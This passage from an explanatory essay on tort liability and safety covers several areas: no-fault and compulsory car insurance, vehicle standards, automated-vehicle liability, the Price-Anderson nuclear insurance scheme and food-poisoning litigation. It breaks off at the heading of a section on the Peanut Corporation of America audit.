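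Laws outside the United States went further. Quebec abolished all lawsuits over traffic injuries in 1978. The economist Rose Anne Devlin compared the province with neighbouring Ontario and estimated that fatal accidents rose by 9.6%. However, until 1992 Quebec drivers' premiums for injury cover didn't depend on their demerit points. Drivers there in the 1980s therefore faced neither lawsuits nor higher injury premiums for bad driving, and the accident figures can't show whether the end of lawsuits or the lack of a surcharge mattered more.

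Taken together, the studies make it more likely than not that drivers' liability prevents some deaths that policing and licensing do not. The reduction in deaths could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to several per cent.

### What the lawsuits cost

Even if no-fault causes extra deaths, it could still lower *T*, the cost of harm plus precautions, or at least save enough in legal costs to justify itself. As an illustration, a 6% increase in traffic deaths nationwide would have meant at least 2,400 more deaths a year, or $12 billion at $5 million a life. Americans were spending about $100 billion a year on car insurance when Cohen and Dehejia wrote, so a national no-fault system would have had to save about an eighth of all premiums to make up for the deaths alone.

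No-fault paid victims faster and covered more of their medical bills and lost wages. Its supporters had promised lower costs, but medical claims rose so sharply that it ended up costing more than the tort system it replaced, according to Insurance Journal's (2010) report on the RAND study. Some states went back to ordinary tort law. The failure had more to do with medical bills than with careless driving, so it provides little evidence about whether liability makes people drive better.

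### Compulsory insurance

Many drivers are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay a damages award, so they have less reason to fear a lawsuit. If the state makes them buy insurance, they at least have to pay a premium, and their victims have someone to collect from. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because drivers with something to lose have less reason to be careful once an insurer covers their liability. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

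Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Each one-point fall was associated with about 2% more traffic deaths. To estimate this second figure, they used changes in the share of uninsured drivers that resulted from the insurance laws, because a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect if, for example, dangerous roads lead drivers to buy insurance.

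The result is less solid than the one on no-fault. Cohen and Dehejia also looked directly at deaths from 1970 to 1998 and found no clear change after states made insurance compulsory. They suggest that newly insured drivers became less careful, while those who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, became more careful. The years covered may also matter, because the 2% estimate comes from a shorter period, as figures on uninsured drivers began only in 1976.

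A later study of American states, *On the Road Again*, used data from 1982 to 2006 on the minimum insurance coverage each state required. Increases in the minimum were associated with higher traffic death rates. This fits the moral hazard explanation, although states that raise their minimums may differ in other ways from those that don't.

Insurers can restore some of the incentive to drive carefully that is lost under no-fault by charging bad drivers more. Cummins and colleagues recommended heavier surcharges for drivers with poor records as a way to keep no-fault without its effect on deaths. Surcharges don't require a lawsuit, but the insurer must be able to observe how its customers behave. This is fairly easy with drivers because insurers can look at their accidents and speeding tickets.

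### Lives saved by vehicle standards

Regulation of carmakers is credited with larger safety gains than liability. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, estimated in 2015 that safety technologies associated with its standards had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half, and the rest came from improvements such as airbags, better brakes and steering columns that collapse in a crash.

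The estimate covers more than the effect of the standards, because it includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted before any rule required it. Seat belts also save only people who wear them, and belt use owes a good deal to state laws. NHTSA's statisticians mostly calculated how much each device reduces the chance of dying, then applied that reduction to the crashes that happened. For seat belts, this calculation takes the number of crashes as given.

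The economist Sam Peltzman had disputed that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that people who feel safer drive faster or less carefully, which cancels out some of the benefit. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required equipment. Peltzman used the years before the federal standards to project the death rate, and found that the actual rate afterwards was no lower than projected. He concluded that drivers had offset almost all of the gain. Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and there were more nonfatal accidents.

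Peltzman's argument resembles Helland and Tabarrok's finding that owners of old aircraft took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. In both cases, people respond to a change in what they would lose in an accident. But a complete offset is a much stronger claim than a partial one, and it depends on a projection of road deaths without the standards. Small changes in that projection can remove the result.

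Seat belt laws allow a better test because states passed them at different times. An earlier study by Cohen and the economist Liran Einav found that the laws did not make drivers careless enough to increase deaths. Cohen and Dehejia contrast this with their own results, but leave open why drivers seemed to respond to insurance and not to belts. One possible reason is that a belt, unlike insurance, does not reduce what a driver has to pay for hitting someone else. On this evidence, NHTSA's total may be somewhat too high, but drivers are unlikely to have offset most of it by driving less carefully.

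### Whether product liability adds to the standards

Nobody has comparable figures for lives saved by suing carmakers. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that the safety benefit is probably small for widely sold products. Buyers avoid a car known to catch fire, so the manufacturer already has a strong reason to make it safe, and regulators add to that pressure. Lawsuits can improve safety only where pressure from buyers and regulators is insufficient, and Polinsky and Shavell found little statistical evidence that lawsuits do so.

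Polinsky and Shavell gave similar answers to the other arguments for product liability. It can make prices reflect risk, which discourages people from buying dangerous products, but legal expenses push prices up too far. It compensates victims, but many of them already have health or life insurance. By their estimate, legal and administrative costs are at least as large as the payments victims receive. They accepted that product liability is more useful where customers know little about a product and regulation is weak.

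Shavell's position is compatible with his models from the 1980s, even though those models supplied much of the case for using regulation and liability together. The basic model leaves out the effect of a firm's reputation on its sales, and the cost of running the courts could easily use up the small savings in his numerical example.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), tort law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell had treated a lack of good studies as evidence that liability doesn't work. Consumers can't judge most of the risks in a modern product, and regulators miss some of them, as they later did with General Motors' faulty ignition switch. Goldberg and Zipursky also thought that counting accidents and legal fees leaves out part of tort law's purpose. In their view, tort law gives a person whom a company has wrongfully injured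 the power to hold that company to account, which neither a recall nor a health insurer provides.

The last point is about justice, and accident statistics could not refute it. The dispute over deterrence is factual, but comparing states, as the no-fault studies did, would be a poor way to settle it. Drivers in Michigan respond mainly to Michigan's law, but a carmaker sells the same model in all 50 states and designs it with the whole country's juries in mind. If Ohio limits product liability, the cars sold there barely change, so the difference between Ohio's accident rate and Indiana's barely changes either. Finding no effect from one state's law is therefore almost no evidence about what would happen if every state passed one.

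National changes over time are also little help in separating the effects of liability and safety rules. Federal standards, product liability, consumer safety ratings and belt use all expanded between the 1960s and the 1990s. The death rate per mile fell throughout, but there is no comparable case in which only one of them expanded. Polinsky and Shavell are therefore right that the statistical case for product liability is thin, but it would probably be thin whether or not product liability works.

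### When the car does the driving

Automated driving makes this gap in the evidence more important, because it moves decisions from drivers to manufacturers. A human driver who runs a red light is negligent, but if an automated car runs one, the fault may lie in the software's design, and the victim may need to bring a product liability claim.

Regulators have started to collect the data needed for such claims and any future standards. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use shortly before the impact. Reporting doesn't depend on anyone suing, so it can reveal a pattern long before the first trial. But the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so readers can't tell from the reports whether ten crashes happened over a million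 miles or a hundred million. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also learn of and report more crashes than a competitor that has to wait for complaints.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided the blame between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle with a couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

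In August 2025, a federal jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla contested the verdict after the trial. The punitive award is several times Tesla's share of the compensation, so the financial threat to a manufacturer comes mainly from a jury's view of its conduct rather than from the harm in a single crash. A firm deciding how much to spend on monitoring its drivers will find that view hard to predict.

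Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 instead requires the insurer to compensate the victim first if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, who may be the manufacturer.

This gives victims the main advantage of no-fault insurance, quick payment without a dispute over blame, while keeping the manufacturer liable. It also shifts the difficult lawsuit from an injured pedestrian, who has one claim and little technical knowledge, to an insurer, which may see the same fault in dozens of claims and can afford engineers. Insurers may not sue, however, because recovering a small payment may cost more than it brings in, and they may not want to antagonise a manufacturer that supplies them with customers or data.

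The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely. British roads still have too few of these vehicles to test the Act. It does not cover a system like the one in the Key Largo crash, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. Someone hurt in a similar crash in Britain would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

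## Nuclear power: the record of capped liability and pooled insurance

Britain's rule for self-driving cars makes an insurer pay the victim first and argue about blame afterwards. American law has taken a similar approach to nuclear accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act also caps what the liable parties must pay for one accident. It now makes the owners of all large reactors contribute if any one of those reactors has a serious accident.

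Congress wanted to protect the public against losses and encourage a new industry, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Utilities had largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't buy affordable insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the limits on liability as crucial to the industry's start.

### Two layers of insurance and a promise from Congress

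Suppose an accident at a reactor does $5 billion of damage to the public. The first $500 million comes from private insurance, which the owner must buy for each site. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all of this cover. For a site with one reactor, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.1 million a year, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

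The other $4.5 billion comes from retrospective premiums, which are insurance payments due only after an accident. Each of the 95 reactors in the pool, including one in California that no longer operates, would owe an equal share of about $47 million. The reactor that had the accident would owe the same as the rest.

The most that any reactor can owe is about $158 million, so the two layers together hold

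95 × $158 million + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion.

If claims and legal costs exceed that sum, owners must pay a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. This raises the total to about $16.3 billion.

The money could arrive slowly, because operators have to pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, collecting the full $158 million per reactor takes more than six years. Under the statute, as OpenJurist reproduces it, the NRC can get money sooner by asking Congress for an advance or borrowing from the Treasury, and later premiums repay it with interest. Once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, insurers need its approval to pay out more than 15% of the cap. The court's plan for distributing the money must set some aside for illnesses that may appear years later.

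The owners owe nothing under the Act beyond $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public in full, and the president must send it a plan within 90 days of the court's finding. The Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Congress could tax the reactor owners, use general revenue, or fail to agree.

The industry's share used to be much smaller. At first, private insurers covered $60 million and the government promised up to $500 million. In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's share with retrospective premiums, capped at $5 million per reactor. It raised the cap to $63 million in 1988 and $95.8 million in 2005, and inflation adjustments account for the rest of the increase.

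In 2024, Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The NRC had recommended a 10-year extension, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new types of reactor, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains. The expiry date affects only new reactors, since existing ones keep their coverage for as long as they operate.

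Reactors under 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums, so some new designs fall outside the insurance pool. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale plant with six 77-megawatt reactors. A single policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant. The federal government, rather than other reactor owners, would pay for damages beyond the policy, up to the $560 million limit on liability.

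### Channelling and waived defences

In the brake hose case, the driver had to work out whether to sue the carmaker, the supplier or both. Price-Anderson avoids this problem through channelling, which places all liability for an accident on the plant operator. If a faulty valve causes a radiation leak, the operator's insurance and the retrospective premiums also cover the valve maker's liability to the public.

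Channelling liability to the operator makes better use of scarce insurance. If the operator and each of its suppliers had to insure against the same meltdown, insurers would have to hold money against several policies for a single event. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives this as a reason for making one party exclusively liable. The disadvantage is that suppliers have less to fear from lawsuits by the public, so safety depends more on the operator checking what it buys and on the regulator checking the operator.

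After an accident that the NRC declares extraordinary, the operator can't defend itself by arguing that it wasn't at fault or that the victim was careless. It also can't object that a claim is too late if the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. Until 1988, victims also had to sue within 20 years of the accident, which would have excluded claims for some slow-growing cancers. Victims must still prove that radiation caused their illness, and the operator loses these defences only for claims up to the cap.

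Many European countries belong to the Paris Convention, a treaty that provides compensation in layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists these as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states jointly. Governments supply more than half of the European total, which is only about a tenth of what the American system guarantees.

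### What the schemes have paid

No American accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so no owner has had to pay a retrospective premium. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC puts the total at about $71 million, including litigation costs, out of $140 million of insurance then available. The Congressional Research Service (2018) gave $151 million in an earlier edition of its briefing but now uses the NRC's figure. The lower figure fits better with the briefing's statement, in both editions, that damage has never exceeded the first layer.

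The insurers paid quickly. Their representatives arrived the day after the accident, according to the American Nuclear Society, and opened an office two days later. They paid 3,170 people about $1.2 million for the cost of leaving home, although nobody had ordered a full evacuation. They advanced the money before anyone had settled who was to blame, and families later returned several thousand dollars they hadn't needed. People who claimed for illness fared much worse, and the last litigation ended only in 2003.

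Three Mile Island is good evidence that pooled insurance can pay for losses such as hotel rooms and missed wages, but it doesn't show how the scheme would cope with a catastrophe. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put public damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $90 billion, over five times the American cap for one accident. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar case would be $47.8 billion, counting the second layer three times, which would cover only about half of the damage.

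Japanese law put no cap on the liability of the operator, Tokyo Electric Power. But the company couldn't have paid such a sum on its own, so the government stepped in to finance compensation. In practice, unlimited liability and a cap both left the state responsible for the largest losses, but unlimited liability exposed the operator to a larger loss first. It threatened Tokyo Electric's entire value, while an American owner would pay at most $166 million per reactor, on top of losing the damaged plant.

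A utility worth $50 billion has far less at stake under the Act than under ordinary tort law, because its insurers and the other reactor owners would pay nearly all of the damages. This complicates one defence of liability caps. Trout argues that bankruptcy limits what any company can pay, so the law can improve matters by setting a cap well above the company's assets and requiring insurance up to the cap. That argument still holds for the victims, who have $16.3 billion to claim against, and for a small company whose only asset is one reactor.

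### Why operators inspect each other

Pooling changes who has a reason to prevent an accident. Suppose a safety improvement would cost one owner $2 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of the $5 billion accident by one in 1,000. It would prevent $5 million of expected harm to the public each year, so it is worth buying. But the owner would save only $47,000 a year in expected retrospective premiums. The insurers would save $500,000, and the owners of the other 94 reactors would together save nearly $4.5 million.

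The other owners therefore have good reason to make their colleague buy the improvement, if they can find out that it's needed. But each has only $47,000 at stake and would rather let someone else do the inspecting. An industry body that every operator must join can solve this problem by sharing the cost of inspections among them.

The industry set up such a body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after Three Mile Island. It works alongside the regulator and two insurers.

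| Body | What it does | Its hold over a weak operator |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Licenses plants, writes safety rules and inspects | Can fine the operator or shut the reactor |
| INPO | Inspects plants, and collects and shares good practice | Can take its concerns to the company's board or the NRC |
| American Nuclear Insurers | Covers harm to the public; inspects and rates each site | Can add a surcharge to the premium |
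| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) | Covers damage to the plant itself; employs engineers to prevent losses | Requires its members to belong to INPO |

NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and NEIL is the only company that sells it. An operator that left INPO would therefore risk losing its insurance and breaking federal rules. After a large loss, NEIL can also charge each member up to 10 times its annual premium. It has never done so, but it requires members to have a sound credit rating or provide collateral, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*. This requirement addresses the risk that a member would be judgment-proof when NEIL charged it.

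The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). Trout reports that Rees found INPO very effective. In Rees's most striking case, a utility had ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing them by letter with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The episode also shows that INPO's influence depended heavily on the NRC, which could act on the warnings. Trout, drawing on a later article by Rees and Neil Gunningham, attributes the industry's successful self-regulation to peer pressure, the constant threat of regulation and a shared dependence on public trust. Another meltdown anywhere in the country might have turned voters against every plant.

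Retrospective premiums probably had less to do with it. When the industry founded INPO in 1979, an accident elsewhere could cost an owner no more than $5 million per reactor in such premiums. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988. The larger sums may help keep INPO going, but they can't explain why operators created it.

Accident rates fit the view that plants became safer. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The leading government study of the time estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' figure more accurate.

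However, American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. At the insurers' rate, we would expect about 10 in that time, and the chance of having none would be roughly one in 22,000. So either reactors became much safer or the insurers' figure was too high. It may have been too high because, as Trout notes elsewhere, insurers charge extra when they are uncertain. One meltdown in the industry's early decades isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

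If reactors did become safer, INPO is only one possible reason. The NRC tightened its own rules after 1979 and began to require the cleanup insurance. Owners had also just seen a company lose an almost new reactor in one morning. All of these changes affected every plant in the country at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of reactors for comparison.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say its liability cap is a subsidy because it lets the industry avoid paying the full cost of the worst accidents. If owners had to insure against those accidents, they argue, nuclear electricity would cost more and investors might choose other sources of power. The government pays nothing under the cap unless a catastrophe happens.

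The size of the subsidy depends heavily on how often meltdowns happen, as a rough calculation shows. If an accident does $90 billion of damage, as at Fukushima, the cap leaves victims or taxpayers to bear about $74 billion. Most meltdowns would do less damage, as Three Mile Island did, so suppose that one in 10 is this bad. The uncovered harm then averages about $370,000 per reactor per year if meltdowns happen once in 20,000 reactor-years, and about $18 million if they happen once in 400.

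For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, the first figure adds about 5 cents to the cost of a megawatt-hour and the second about $2.30. At a wholesale price of $40, the cap could be worth about 0.1% of the price or almost 6%. The record since 1979 makes the higher figure hard to believe for today's plants. But the calculation leaves out accidents worse than Fukushima, which a reactor near a large city could cause.

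Supporters reply that no private insurer would cover the whole risk at a price an owner could afford. The history of the first layer supports them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that American Nuclear Insurers has barely raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Its member companies have kept more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to other insurers, which suggests that they trust their own estimates. Yet after more than 60 years of experience, they still don't offer much more than $500 million.

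This reply explains why Congress passed the Act, but it doesn't answer the charge of subsidy. When insurers refuse to cover a reactor accident, people living nearby or taxpayers bear the risk. A better reply is that ordinary tort law would also leave them with much of it. Without a cap, an owner would pay until it went bankrupt, and victims would bear the remaining losses after years of litigation. Compared with that, the Act's subsidy is smaller than the calculation suggests. For an owner with few assets, it may be negative, because the Act requires the owner to buy insurance and commit to retrospective premiums that it could otherwise have avoided.

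### Insurers as private regulators

American Nuclear Insurers sends its own engineers to inspect the plants it covers. Legal scholars disagree more generally about whether insurers make their customers safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of what regulators and courts do, since they have to assess risks, judge which precautions are worthwhile and investigate accidents. An insurer can charge careless customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover them or pay for safety research. Unlike a government inspector, it also has money at stake.

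Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often don't try to make their customers safer. An insurer that spends money making a factory safer may lose the factory's business to a rival, which can offer a lower premium because it didn't pay for the improvement. Insurers also compete for business by charging too little for risk. Some help customers avoid liability through paperwork that doesn't improve safety, or by keeping damaging information from coming out. In such cases, moral hazard is likely to outweigh anything insurers do to reduce risk.

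Trout tries to settle the matter by asking when each side is right. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could gain from his conclusions, although he states that it didn't fund the article. He points out that insurers can improve on liability alone only where something prevents companies from taking enough care. The standard example is the judgment-proof problem, where a company could never pay for a disaster but can still be made to pay a premium every year. Overconfident managers and fierce competition can also lead companies to take too little care.

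Even then, Trout thinks insurers will make a serious effort only under certain conditions. They do more when they have a few large customers, because one policy worth hundreds of millions of dollars justifies sending engineers. A monopoly helps, since no rival can poach a customer that has become safer, and compulsory insurance stops that customer from cancelling. Mutuals and specialists tend to do better than general insurers. Insurance is poorly suited to harm that takes decades to appear, because insurers can't adjust premiums in time to respond to the behaviour that caused it.

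Clear, strict liability also helps. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by the customs of its industry. An insurer covering the whole industry might prefer those customs to stay undemanding, since a better standard at one plant could make all its other customers look careless. Under strict liability, the insurer pays regardless of fault, so it can save money only by preventing harm or disputing what caused it.

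Nuclear power meets nearly all of these conditions, so it should be one of the best cases for regulation by insurers. But Trout built his framework partly from the nuclear example, so its fit is not an independent test. The pollution research he summarizes is more convincing, because the industries it covers have enough accidents for researchers to count. Compulsory insurance improved the record of American oil and gas drillers, many of them too small to pay for the damage they might do, and insurance also appears to have reduced leaks from underground storage tanks. But some studies found that insured companies became less careful about frequent, minor pollution.

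For reactors, the evidence is mostly about what insurers do. American Nuclear Insurers gives each site an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the site's premium. The insurer's *Engineering for Safety* describes its inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and INPO. According to Trout, the ratings agree fairly well with the NRC's reports and INPO's usually private safety index. This agreement is reassuring about the insurers' judgment, but it also means that an operator may learn little from the ratings that it hasn't already learned from the NRC and INPO.

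The surcharge can't matter much. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses nearly $1 million each day it is shut, almost as much as the average annual premium. The NRC's power to keep a reactor shut for a month is therefore a far stronger threat than any plausible increase in the price of insurance. If insurers influence safety at nuclear plants, they probably do it through their engineers' recommendations.

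Insurers also have little data for judging the risk of a meltdown. *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*, a paper from the liability insurers, describes a mainly qualitative process, because there are too few losses for the usual statistics. Insurers have had more data about smaller risks. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* explains that claims over routine exposure at work were becoming a more realistic source of losses, so the insurers' engineers began to concentrate on how plants managed that exposure.

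### Too few accidents to measure liability's effect

Nuclear power offers no comparison like those researchers could make between drivers in states with and without no-fault insurance, or between older and newer aircraft. Price-Anderson is a federal law that applies to every large reactor on nearly the same terms. Congress passed it before the commercial industry had really begun, so there is no earlier period in which American power reactors operated under ordinary tort law.

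Even a perfect experiment would take too long to show whether full liability reduces meltdowns. Suppose full liability would halve the rate, from one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years to one per 20,000. With 95 reactors, there would be about one meltdown every two centuries instead of one every century. The 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island are consistent with either rate, and with a rate several times higher.

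Comparing countries doesn't help much either. Japan had unlimited liability and suffered a disaster at Fukushima after an earthquake and tsunami, while the United States capped liability and had no disaster on that scale. But the two countries' regulators and coastlines differed as much as their liability laws, so the comparison doesn't show that caps make reactors safer. The accident does show that unlimited liability isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe, as Shavell's model would predict when the damage far exceeds what the operator can pay.

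Smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures, are common enough to count, so they would be a good way to study INPO's inspections or the NRC's rules. They are less useful for studying liability, because each one loses the plant's owner electricity sales, which gives the owner a strong reason to avoid them whether or not anyone could sue.

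## Food safety: evidence from outbreaks, claims and audits

Even under strict liability, someone with food poisoning has to show which product made them ill. They usually can't tell, whereas people who live near a leaking reactor know whose reactor it is. Illness from the parasite *Cyclospora*, for example, typically starts about a week after the meal, according to National Law Review's *FDA Plans Measures to Mitigate and Prevent Cyclospora Outbreaks* (2026). By then the patient has eaten many other things and thrown away the packaging.

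### How few illnesses could lead to a claim

In *Estimates*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, attributes 9.9 million foodborne illnesses in 2019 to six major pathogens, and 53,300 hospitalisations and 931 deaths to seven. To make these estimates, CDC staff start with the cases that surveillance systems record and adjust for people who never saw a doctor or never had a test. They then remove infections that people caught abroad or from something other than food. For the six pathogens, removing these infections reduces the total from 37.6 million illnesses to 9.9 million, as CDC's *Burden of Foodborne Illness in the United States* explains.

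A victim has the best chance of a claim when health officials recognise an outbreak, meaning that several people became ill from the same source. Between 2009 and 2015, health departments reported about 101,000 illnesses, 5,700 hospitalisations and 145 deaths from food outbreaks to the CDC. The table compares the yearly averages with the estimates for 2019.

| | Estimated total, 2019 | Yearly average in reported outbreaks, 2009–15 | Share in outbreaks |
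|---|---|---|---|
| Illnesses | 9.9 million | 14,400 | 1 in 690 |
| Hospitalisations | 53,300 | 810 | 1 in 65 |
| Deaths | 931 | 21 | 1 in 45 |

The row for hospitalisations matters most, because few people would sue over two days of diarrhoea even if they knew who had caused it. The comparison is rough because the years differ. The estimates also cover only a few pathogens, while the outbreak reports cover all causes, so the true shares are probably lower. In many outbreaks, officials never identify the food, but a victim can sometimes sue without an outbreak, such as when a laboratory finds the bacteria that made her ill in her leftovers. Even with generous allowances, the chance of a suit (the *q* in Shavell's model) is far below 50%, the lowest value in his worked example.

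It also varies a lot between companies. A factory that ships one contaminated batch to 30 states may make hundreds of people ill in the same fortnight, and officials are likely to notice. A café that makes one customer ill each month may never hear about it. Liability therefore gives large processors a much stronger reason to be careful than it gives businesses whose victims fall ill one at a time.

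### What juries award and what settlements hide

*Product Liability and Microbial Foodborne Illness* (Buzby, Frenzen and Rasco, 2001) examined 175 jury trials over contaminated food from 1988 to 1997. The victims won 55 of them, or 31.4%. Amber Waves (2004), the Department of Agriculture's magazine, gives the results by severity of illness. The last column counts a lost case as an award of zero.

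| Illness | Trials | Share won by victims | Average award per trial (1998 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 6 | 66.7% | $183,053 |
| Hospitalised and survived | 60 | 31.7% | $44,713 |
| Other | 109 | 29.4% | $32,563 |

The median award among the winners was only $25,560, before lawyers' fees. Amber Waves reports that two awards made up 51% of the $7.3 million that all 55 winners received, so the averages depend heavily on those two cases. The figures for deaths come from only six trials.

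A later thesis, *Penalties for Foodborne Illness*, found much the same in 511 trials between 1979 and 2014. Victims won 34.8% of them, with a median award of $32,264. They were more likely to win if someone had identified the pathogen, and less likely if the defendant was wealthy or called expert witnesses. Wealthy companies may win more often because they settle the claims they expect to lose and take only the weak ones to trial, rather than because their wealth influences verdicts.

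The same problem affects all the verdict data. Legal observers suspect that as many as 95% of food poisoning claims settle confidentially. If so, 175 trials would correspond to about 3,500 claims over ten years, still very few compared with millions of illnesses a year. Settled claims are probably stronger than those that go to trial, so the 31.4% success rate at trial is a poor guide to the chances of a victim with good evidence. Settlements can also be much larger than jury awards. By 2014, a single law firm had recovered more than $500 million for outbreak victims, according to Food Safety News' *Process and substance in third party food safety audits* (2014).

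Jury verdicts therefore understate what food companies pay, by an unknown amount. Confidential settlements may also weaken deterrence, because only the company and its insurer learn what the contamination cost. The effect of lawsuits on food companies' precautions has been "largely unstudied", in the words of USDA Economic Research Service's *Juries award higher amounts for severe foodborne illnesses*, partly for lack of data on settlements.

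### Jack in the Box

The best-known American food lawsuits followed an outbreak at the hamburger chain Jack in the Box. Between November 1992 and February 1993, laboratories confirmed more than 500 infections with *E. coli* O157:H7 in four western states, and four children died. The chain had undercooked contaminated beef. Washington State had recently raised the required cooking temperature for hamburgers to 155°F, but the chain was still cooking to the federal standard of 140°F.

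Hundreds of victims sued, and most settled. The largest reported settlement, $15.6 million for a girl who had been in a coma, was more than twice what all 55 winners in Buzby and colleagues' sample received combined. Lupo reports in *Foodborne Illness Attorney Bill Marler* that this litigation was the first over food poisoning for Marler, a Seattle lawyer who has since represented thousands of victims.

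The company changed its methods in 1993, while the lawsuits were still under way. It hired a food scientist, David Theno, who introduced a system called hazard analysis and critical control points. A company using it lists the steps where contamination can enter the food or survive, sets a measurable limit for each critical step, such as a cooking temperature, and records whether staff meet that limit. Theno also made suppliers test their beef for O157:H7.

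In September 1994, the Department of Agriculture announced that it would treat raw ground beef containing O157:H7 as adulterated, and soon began testing for the bacteria. Meat and grocery trade groups sued to stop the testing and lost. In 1996, the department issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt hazard-control plans like the one at Jack in the Box. Large plants had to comply from 1998 and the smallest from 2000.

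Lawsuits clearly produced the compensation. They probably also contributed to the company's new controls, since its managers knew in early 1993 that they faced hundreds of claims. But sales had fallen sharply within weeks, and another outbreak could have destroyed the business even if nobody had been able to sue. One company's record isn't enough to separate these motives.

The case that litigation led to the government's decisions is weaker. No court ordered the department to ban the bacteria or require hazard plans, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had recommended such a system for meat inspection in 1985. The deaths, the news coverage and campaigning by victims' parents put pressure on officials. Lawsuits helped keep the outbreak in the news, but nobody can say whether the department would have acted later or less firmly without them.

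Regulation's influence on liability is easier to trace than liability's influence on regulation. After 1994, a victim who could show that ground beef contained E. coli O157:H7 could also show that the seller had broken federal law.

### How buyers, insurers and auditors respond

In *Outbreak* (2019), the law professor Timothy Lytton argues that government regulation of food and private oversight depend on each other, and that neither works well without the other. A lawsuit can therefore affect much more than the company that pays.

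Suppose a supermarket has to compensate customers who ate contaminated spinach. It may then require every spinach grower it buys from to carry liability insurance and pass a yearly audit. Growers tired of meeting different demands from 20 buyers may agree on a common standard. Regulators can borrow from that standard when they write rules, and after the next outbreak, lawyers can cite both the standard and the rules to argue that a grower took too little care.

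Lytton's main examples involve leafy greens. In California, government inspectors check whether handlers follow a standard that the industry wrote. Under a later federal rule, private auditors check whether farms follow the government's standard. Each arrangement makes up for one side's shortage of staff or expertise.

Insurers can also press farms to improve safety. In a trade column about Lytton's work, Smoley notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacks the staff to enforce its rules on farms, which leaves a gap for insurers and large buyers such as Costco to fill. *Insurers and food safety, part 2*, also by Smoley, describes how an underwriter who finds a weakness at a farm can raise the premium until the grower fixes it, but this doesn't show how often insurers do so. Farms are small and numerous and can change insurers, so by the conditions Trout set out for nuclear power,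 insurers have less reason to pay for inspections.

Buyers rely heavily on private audits. Food Safety News reports that auditing firms inspect many thousands of food businesses a year, possibly more than governments do. Retailers demand the audits, but the suppliers choose and pay the auditors. This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who fails too many plants may lose customers.

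### The audit at the Peanut Corporation of America

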